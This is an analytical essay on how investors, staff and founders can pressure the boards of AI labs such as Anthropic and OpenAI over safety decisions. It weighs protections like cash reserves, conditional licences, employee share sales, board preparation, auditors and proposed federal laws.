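Anthropic's trust is still vulnerable to the kind of revolt that defeated OpenAI's board. In November 2023 a popular founder and nearly all the staff had to threaten to wreck OpenAI to get their way. Anthropic's founders and staff have a legal procedure for overruling the trust, so a similar revolt could succeed without anyone resigning. That is safer for the company, but it leaves the trust weaker against founders backed by the staff than against outside investors.

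How much this matters depends on how employees vote. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, so they may be more committed to safety than investors are, but they also own shares. If the trust blocked a lucrative model and the share price fell, they would be voting on a decision that had just cost them money.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most serious public test so far came from the American military. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that in early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws. Governments normally use such laws against suppliers they consider a security risk. Anthropic stood to lose its military work, and perhaps business from Pentagon contractors.

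Investors may have privately urged Anthropic to settle, since a company preparing to list its shares would rather not be fighting the government. If they did, they had no visible success. Anthropic also did not run short of money. In May, with the case undecided, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). That was about two and a half times its February valuation.

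According to AllMind, a federal court in northern California closed the case on 27 August, ruling that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation. Hegseth had acted under two laws, so the ruling may not have settled the whole dispute.

The Pentagon, however, made its threat as a customer, not an investor. It owned no shares in Anthropic, so it could not mark down the value of a holding or refuse to join the next funding round. It also had less reason than an investor to hold back, because it risked only losing access to a product it wanted.

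The two kinds of threat also differ on Wertheimer's test. The Pentagon was free to stop buying from Anthropic, but Anthropic had a right not to suffer unlawful retaliation. If the court is right, the Pentagon went beyond hard bargaining, unlike an investor who declines to buy more shares.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders would risk some business to keep a safety limit. It is weak evidence about the trust, because managers had set the limits and the trustees did not have to overrule anyone. It also did not show how investors would react to a very expensive decision, because Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that they could regard losing the military business as a small loss. A better test would be a decision to hold back a model that most customers wanted.

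Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic would slow development only if the whole industry did, and it told investors that it would fall behind its rivals unless it could use AI to improve its own AI. People who bought shares on those terms have not agreed to a pause by Anthropic alone, and might sell quickly if it paused. OpenAI, by contrast, warned its early investors in writing to think of their money as a donation.

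### A market price in place of private marks

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). On 20 November, their second day of trading, they fell back almost to that price before closing at $88.91, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. A week later they were selling for about $90 to $92. These prices cover little more than a week, which is too short to show how shareholders would react to a costly safety decision.

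The listing has nonetheless removed most of the discretion over valuing private shares that let investors use those valuations as pressure. An investor with Class A shares now has a quoted price to report. Class N shares don't trade, but they carry the same claim on profits and generally turn into Class A shares when sold to an outsider, so a holder would struggle to justify a very different value. Before the listing, investors had to estimate much more. AllMind notes that Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in one quarter of 2026.

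A large investor could still threaten to sell. At the closing price on 20 November, Amazon's stake was worth about $220 billion. If news of a sale pushed the price down by 5%, that stake would lose about $11 billion in value. The directors would therefore have reason to doubt the threat unless Amazon wanted to sell anyway.

Small shareholders may influence the board as much by selling their shares as they would by making a demand. If thousands of them sell after the board delays a model, the share price falls within minutes, and the directors have nobody to negotiate with.

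A lower price makes it dearer to raise money, though for Anthropic the effect is modest. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into a fund for charitable purposes, which implies a total of about 17 billion. Suppose it wants to raise $50 billion by selling new shares:

| Share price | New shares needed | New investors' part of the company | Value of 10,000 employee shares |
|---|---|---|---|
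| $90 | 556 million | 3.2% | $900,000 |
| $60 | 833 million | 4.7% | $600,000 |

If the share price falls by a third, the existing owners give up an extra 1.5% of the company in the next share sale. An employee who has not sold loses a third of the value of their shares. A lower price is therefore more likely to put pressure on the board through its staff than through the next share sale.

Executives also face pressure from the share price. Rao's *Form 4*, a filing that company officers must make when they trade, shows that Anthropic's chief financial officer still had about 11 million options from one grant after selling some shares on 27 November. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of those options by about $11 million. Someone in that position may give honest advice about a delay, but could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on how the market reacts.

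Many investors have accepted weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms, so the comparison does not prove that insulating managers raises returns. Most of those companies also gave the extra votes to people who wanted to make money, rather than to a trust that might give up some profit.

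The listing has also made it much easier for shareholders to sue the directors over how they balance profit and mission. At $88.91 a share, about 22,500 shares meet the $2 million threshold for bringing such a suit. For a careful board, the time and embarrassment would probably be a greater burden than the damages.

### Money that no longer depends on one backer

Anthropic completed the share sale on 20 November, along with a private sale of stock to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner estimates that the two sales raised about $117 billion after fees. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand. The total of about $248 billion is roughly three and a half times the $70.7 billion in computing and other commitments due over the next year, not counting revenue or other costs.

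A threat to withhold new money is therefore much weaker than it was. For now, Anthropic appears at least as financially comfortable as the board in the earlier example, which had two years of cash. Its third-quarter operating loss was $567 million on revenue of $17 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its finances could worsen as its much larger long-term commitments fall due.

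The listing also brought Anthropic some of its promised funding without the original conditions. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion under certain conditions, and the chipmaker AMD had agreed to provide up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. In the private sale, Google bought about $10 billion of stock and AMD bought $2.5 billion, and both purchases count towards those commitments. Up to about $12.5 billion more still depends on the original conditions.

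Google's conditions matter most for safety. Rijo reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target. Under a contract like Google's, a pause could reduce Anthropic's sales and then some of its funding. But Anthropic has $248 billion available, so the board could afford to lose Google's last $10 billion.

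The seven buyers in the private sale were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners. All received non-voting stock. But five already sell Anthropic chips or computing power, directly or through partners, and their contracts give them rights that their shares don't. Broadcom, for instance, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

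### Staff who can sell and leave

The listing does less to stop investors from backing a rival. An employee who joins a competitor loses their Class E stock, but that stock has no monetary value. The rule stops employees who leave for a rival from voting on the trust's future, but gives those still at the company little financial reason to stay.

Employees can also now sell their shares without waiting for a tender offer. At OpenAI in 2023, staff depended on one investor's purchase for a payout, which made the threat of its collapse so powerful. Anthropic's staff were in a stronger position even before the listing. Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation* reports that they sold less than the $6 billion of shares that investors wanted to buy. Because many of them chose not to sell, an investor's threat to cancel the purchase would have put little pressure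 on them.

But staff with cash find it easier to leave. On 27 November the chief financial officer sold shares for about $75 million, roughly three fifths of what Anthropic raised in its first funding round in 2021. Starting a frontier laboratory costs far more today, and nothing suggests that this sale was meant to fund one. Still, a group of senior researchers with fortunes of that size could pay for the first months of a spinout themselves and wait to seek investors until they had results to show.

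## Which protections answer which threat

Anthropic's cash protects its board from an investor who refuses to provide more, but it does not stop researchers from leaving to start a rival. Boards therefore need to know which threat each protection guards against and what drawbacks it has.

### Robustness and legal authority

A structure is robust to a move if the board can decide against investors' wishes and the company can still pay its staff, run its products and continue its research afterwards. Legal authority only gives the board the right to make the decision. On 20 November 2023, OpenAI's directors still had all their legal authority and had just used it to appoint Shear, but nearly all the employees were threatening to leave.

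Directors who would rather close the company than change their decision may be impossible to coerce, but that doesn't make the structure robust. In the earlier model, the board yields if p × L is greater than M. A robust structure keeps L, the loss from the investor's move, so low that the board can keep its decision even if it is certain the investor will act. Other protections lower p, the chance that the investor acts, by giving the investor more to lose. They may deter the move, but the company is just as fragile if the investor acts anyway.

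Weiss suggests asking which stakeholder is most essential to a startup's survival. A board should also ask how easily that stakeholder could leave. A supplier that would lose its largest customer by leaving is less dangerous than a research team with jobs waiting elsewhere.

### Cash reserves and endowments

In the runway example, the board could ignore any threat to withhold money if the company had 24 months of cash, but not if it had only 12. To get from 12 months to 24, the company must raise another $12 billion, which means selling 13% of itself at a valuation of $80 billion before the new money. The existing owners don't lose if the price is fair, but the cash sits idle while rivals spend theirs on computers. Managers with two years of cash can also persist with a failed project for longer.

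A reserve also helps against a markdown, because the company doesn't have to sell shares while the price is low. It helps much less against a hire-away offer, because matching a rival's offer to a whole research team could use up the reserve. Managers may also spend the money before a crisis comes, so the board should insist on approving any spending that would take the reserve below an agreed level.

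An endowment is an invested fund that pays out a small part of its value each year. At 4% a year, an endowment would need $300 billion to cover this company's losses, nearly four times what the company is worth. An endowment is more practical for the guardians' own expenses. A $500 million fund would give them $20 million a year for technical staff, lawyers and independent tests, and neither managers nor investors could cut it off. The fund should not consist mainly of the company's own shares, because they would lose value in the crisis the fund was supposed to help with.

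### Capital committed in advance

If an investor promises to pay fixed sums on fixed dates, with no right to reconsider, withholding the money breaks a contract. The double funding rounds that Goodwin describes work partly this way, since the investor agrees to the later price at the start.

An investor that commits gives up the right to stop funding the company. In the earlier prototype example, being unable to stop after a failure made the investor $30 million worse off on average, so it would want cheaper shares in return. A company with proven revenue should get better terms, because its investor is less likely to want to stop.

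If payment depends on commercial milestones, the contract could extend each deadline by the length of any delay the board orders for safety reasons. An investor might reasonably ask for an outside auditor to confirm those reasons.

An investor may also break its promise. Georgetown paid Basho's loan weeks late, and a company about to miss its payroll can't wait for a court to rule. The parties can put the money in escrow, an account controlled by an independent agent, when they sign. But the investor must then find the whole sum at once, and venture funds usually collect money from their own backers in instalments.

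### Many small investors

If one investor is due to provide all of a $10 billion round and refuses, the example company loses enough funding to cover ten months of net spending. If no investor is due to provide more than 5%, one refusal removes at most about two weeks' worth. It is also a weaker signal, because outsiders can't tell whether a small investor has lost faith in the company or is just short of money.

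If a company raises money from many small investors, it has to negotiate with more people, and its secrets are more likely to leak. Perhaps no investor will have a large enough stake to bother monitoring the managers or leading a rescue. The protection fails if the investors all react in the same way. Many small funds follow a lead investor that has studied the company closely, so a board with 50 backers may still depend on one firm's opinion. Having many investors also offers little protection against markdowns, since Fidelity's valuations of X made headlines even though Fidelity was a minority investor.

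### Non-voting shares and founder control

None of the three moves requires a vote, so non-voting shares do not directly stop any of them. But these shares make it harder for investors to turn a temporary advantage into permanent control. If investors also have no blocking rights, the company can look for money elsewhere, which Basho could not do without Georgetown's consent.

Founder control can protect a company's mission from investors, but it can also make it harder for directors to remove a founder who they think threatens that mission. According to Goodwin, founders of the most sought-after AI startups are negotiating shares that typically carry ten votes each, as well as vetoes over financings and the hiring and firing of executives. Their rights over board seats can continue after they stop running the company. If Altman had held a veto over firing executives in 2023, the directors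 might have been unable to dismiss him.

These terms are also hard to undo. Goodwin points out that the founders of Google and Facebook still have the control they secured when investors were competing to invest in their companies. Before agreeing to such terms, a mission-driven board should therefore decide what happens if it falls out with the founder.

### Contracts with a strategic investor

Making a strategic investor promise not to hire the company's staff is legally risky. California courts may refuse to enforce a broad promise, and American antitrust law generally forbids competing employers from agreeing not to hire each other's workers, unless the restriction is a reasonable part of a genuine joint project. A ban would also make it harder for employees to leave if the company became unsafe.

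A better approach is to make the investor's licence conditional, for example by ending it if the investor hires more than a tenth of the company's staff within a year. Employees could still leave, but the investor could not have both the team and the technology. The clause must end access to existing models, because a company without staff won't produce new ones. It would not deter other employers from hiring the staff, and a court might still find it too restrictive.

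A computing contract can guarantee a minimum amount of capacity, forbid the supplier from suspending service over a governance dispute, and require long notice before termination. Three months would be very little time for a frontier laboratory to move its computing to another supplier. A second supplier adds protection, though the company may have to pay for capacity it doesn't need.

Suppliers usually want long spending commitments in exchange for guaranteed capacity. These contracts make a cut-off less likely but shorten the company's runway if its sales fall. They also don't oblige the supplier to provide any capacity beyond what it promised.

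### Regular share sales for employees

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff were waiting for a single investor to buy their shares in one sale. A company can instead arrange a sale every quarter, with several buyers. If OpenAI had divided its $1 billion tender offer into four equal sales, cancelling one would have put about $325,000 per employee at stake instead of $1.3 million, assuming the money was split evenly among staff.

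Goodwin reports that some AI financing contracts already include set periods for selling shares, often timed to suit founders' taxes. A company could negotiate the same for its staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that OpenAI later moved towards more frequent share sales, partly to satisfy current and former employees.

Even with regular share sales, OpenAI's employees would still have had a lot to lose. Lightcap estimated their equity at $25 billion or more, so the tender offer covered at most 4% of it. The rest would have lost value if the company had collapsed. Frequent sales also give employees cash that makes it easier to leave, and new prices each quarter let employees see how much a safety decision has cost.

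### Preparation by the board

Preparation is easier than the other protections and doesn't require investors' consent. Before dismissing a chief executive, directors can find a successor who has agreed to serve, take legal advice on what they may disclose, and write a specific explanation for staff. They can also ask a few respected senior employees whether they would publicly support the decision.

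This makes a mass departure less likely, because employees can judge the reasons and see who will lead them. Investors also have less reason to mark down their stakes out of uncertainty. The main drawback is the risk of a leak, since anyone the directors consult might warn the chief executive. Employees who help the directors could also lose their jobs if the board is defeated.

Directors also need to judge a product's safety correctly. Weiss warns that outside directors who know less than the founders may block a safe product because they wrongly suspect that the founders' advice is self-interested. Weiss suggests that professional guardians could serve several startups, which would spread the cost of their expertise. They would need strict confidentiality rules, since the startups might compete with each other.

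Directors may not hear about a dangerous model in time. Stokel-Walker explains that at OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides under the company's safety framework whether a model is safe enough to release. A board that depends on the same managers for information has little chance to prepare.

### Protection from outside the company

Investors gain less by pressing directors to give up their powers if a state attorney general would object. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware have some of this effect. This protection depends on elected officials whose priorities may change, and it doesn't keep money or staff at the company.

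An independent auditor can confirm that a safety problem is real. This helps directors explain a costly decision to staff and new investors, especially if rivals must undergo the same audit. But an auditor chosen and paid by the managers may be reluctant to displease them.

Laws that bind every developer reduce the gain from moving to a less careful rival. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that employees who doubt the dangers of AI can join companies with higher pay and fewer rules, and that like-minded investors can fund those companies. In the earlier example, an investor expected to gain $1.5 billion by backing a rival and to lose $0.8 billion on its existing stake. Suppose $1 billion of that gain would come from releasing a model the old board had blocked, and let *e* be the chance that the law stops the rival from releasing it too:

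O = $1.5 billion − e × $1 billion

The investor does better by staying if O is below $0.8 billion, so the law must have more than a 70% chance of stopping the rival. A weakly enforced law would leave the threat credible. Even a perfectly enforced law would do little in a dispute over a chief executive's honesty, because the rival could hire the staff without lowering its safety standards.

### Commitments and bills in December 2026

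No federal law does this yet. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The six companies have since agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If former employees of the six companies founded a new company next year, it would not be a party to the accord.

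Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups had already argued in a letter to the Senate on 16 September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" and that independent audits should be compulsory (ARI, 2026).

Three federal proposals would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main power over developers |
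|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would reduce a rival's advantage most, because it would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. But it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, which would be December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027.

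A law can also fail to cover the company that the staff join. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered any company that had begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Its stricter tiers depended on what a company and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. According to Policy Gradients, only very large developers would have faced an outside check on whether their safety practices were adequate. A spinout would have spent little at first, so it could have avoided this check even if its staff had come from a company that had to pass it. The revised bill would protect boards better if it closed this gap.

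CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require some developers to report incidents. Neither law imposes duties on the companies that supply computing power.

Some people in the AI industry support common rules. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites a July statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Yet a safety-minded company won't necessarily support strict laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a leaked bill that Anthropic had circulated, calling it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

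### The protections compared

| Protection | Markdown | Withheld money | Rival or hire-away offer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reserve | Partial | Strong | Weak | Idle money |
| Capital committed in advance | Partial | Strong if the investor pays on time | None | Cheaper shares for the investor |
| Many small investors | Weak | Partial | None | Less monitoring, more leaks |
| Non-voting shares and founder control | None | Partial, if investors have no veto | None | Dependence on the founders |
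| Licence that ends after mass hiring | None | None | Strong, but only against the licensee | Worse terms from the investor |
| Guaranteed computing power | None | Strong for promised capacity | Weak | Long spending commitments |
| Regular employee share sales | Weak | Strong against one cancelled sale | Partial | Staff can afford to leave |
| Board preparation | Partial | Weak | Partial | Risk of leaks |
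| Attorney general's oversight | None | Partial, against demands for control | None | Less freedom for the board |
| Independent auditors | Partial | Partial | Partial | Fees and disclosure |
| Laws binding every developer | None | Partial | Partial, in disputes over safety rules | Compliance, and delays to useful products |

No protection fully guards against a markdown, because an investor must be free to report an honest value. The board can only make the lower figure matter less, by not needing to sell shares soon and by giving staff better information. Protection against a rival company is also incomplete, because people remain free to leave.

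### November 2023 with three protections in place

Suppose OpenAI had had three of these protections in November 2023. The first would have ended Microsoft's licence to all of OpenAI's models if Microsoft hired more than a tenth of the staff within a year. The second would have let employees sell shares each quarter to several buyers. Under the third, the board would have had a permanent successor ready and, on the first day, given staff specific written reasons for the dismissal.

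Brockman and some senior researchers would probably still have resigned on Friday out of loyalty to Altman. But other employees could have considered the board's evidence, including its complaint that Altman had given inaccurate information about safety processes. Some might have found it unconvincing. Those who shared the board's concerns could have said so with less fear of retaliation, because a new chief executive would already have been in place.

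Thrive's message on Saturday would have worried employees less if other buyers had been due to buy shares in the next quarter. But those buyers would probably have wanted the right to withdraw if the company was in serious trouble, and most of the employees' equity would still have been at risk.

The largest difference would have come on Sunday night. Microsoft used OpenAI's models in its own products, so hiring the whole staff would have meant losing technology it depended on. Nadella might have offered jobs to Altman and a few dozen others, but he would have had much more to lose by promising jobs to everyone. Toner testified that the offer to all the employees changed the board's thinking, so without it the outcome could have been different.

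The clause could also have backfired. If Nadella had believed that the staff were leaving anyway, he might have given up the licence to keep them from going to Google. Or the staff might have gone to Google or Salesforce, which had no such clause, or to a new company funded by Khosla. Fewer employees might have been willing to wait for a new company, though, because it would have needed months to obtain computers and train its models.

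In the earlier valuation example, OpenAI was worth $81 billion less without its staff. If the directors thought a mass departure was 90% likely, they faced an expected loss of about $73 billion. If the protections had cut that chance to 30%, the expected loss would have been about $24 billion. Both percentages are guesses. The protections would have changed the decision only if the largest expected loss the directors would accept was between those two amounts.

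The board would probably have held out longer and got better terms, perhaps with Altman returning but most of the directors staying. It is less likely to have kept him out for good, because so many employees were loyal to him. Microsoft might have refused the licence clause in January 2023, when OpenAI needed its $10 billion. Preparing a successor and an explanation is the most realistic of the three changes, because the directors could have done it without anyone's permission.

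### Correcting a board that investors cannot pressure

The same protections would help directors who were wrong. A board with two years of cash, guaranteed computing power and loyal staff could block a safe and useful product for a long time before anyone could make it reconsider.

One solution is to let shareholders overrule the guardians by a large majority, as Anthropic's original failsafe did. Suppose outside investors have 60% of the votes, employees 25% and founders 15%. With a 75% threshold, the investors need another 15%, which could be all the founders' votes or three fifths of the employees'. This prevents investors from acting alone, but it would not have stopped a coalition like the one at OpenAI, where staff and investors wanted the same thing.

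A delay protects better against a panic. The company's rules could require shareholders to vote twice, six months apart, before they can remove the guardians. OpenAI's crisis lasted five days, so a six-month wait would have given the directors time to publish their reasons and let someone independent examine them. But the company must be able to survive the delay. If it has only three months of cash, investors can withhold money until the directors resign. The delay also gives guardians who really are ruining the company another six months in control.

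The rules could also let shareholders remove individual guardians and let the remaining guardians choose the replacements. This would deal with one incompetent or dishonest guardian without giving investors control of the mission. It would not help much if all the guardians had made the same mistake.

Courts can also correct trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites Anthropic's lawyers as saying that the company, and stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough, can sue the trustees to enforce the trust. It argues that shareholders would presumably not sue trustees for allowing an unsafe but profitable strategy. Lawsuits would then correct trustees only for being too cautious. Giving an attorney general or an independent safety body the same right to sue would help correct carelessness as well.
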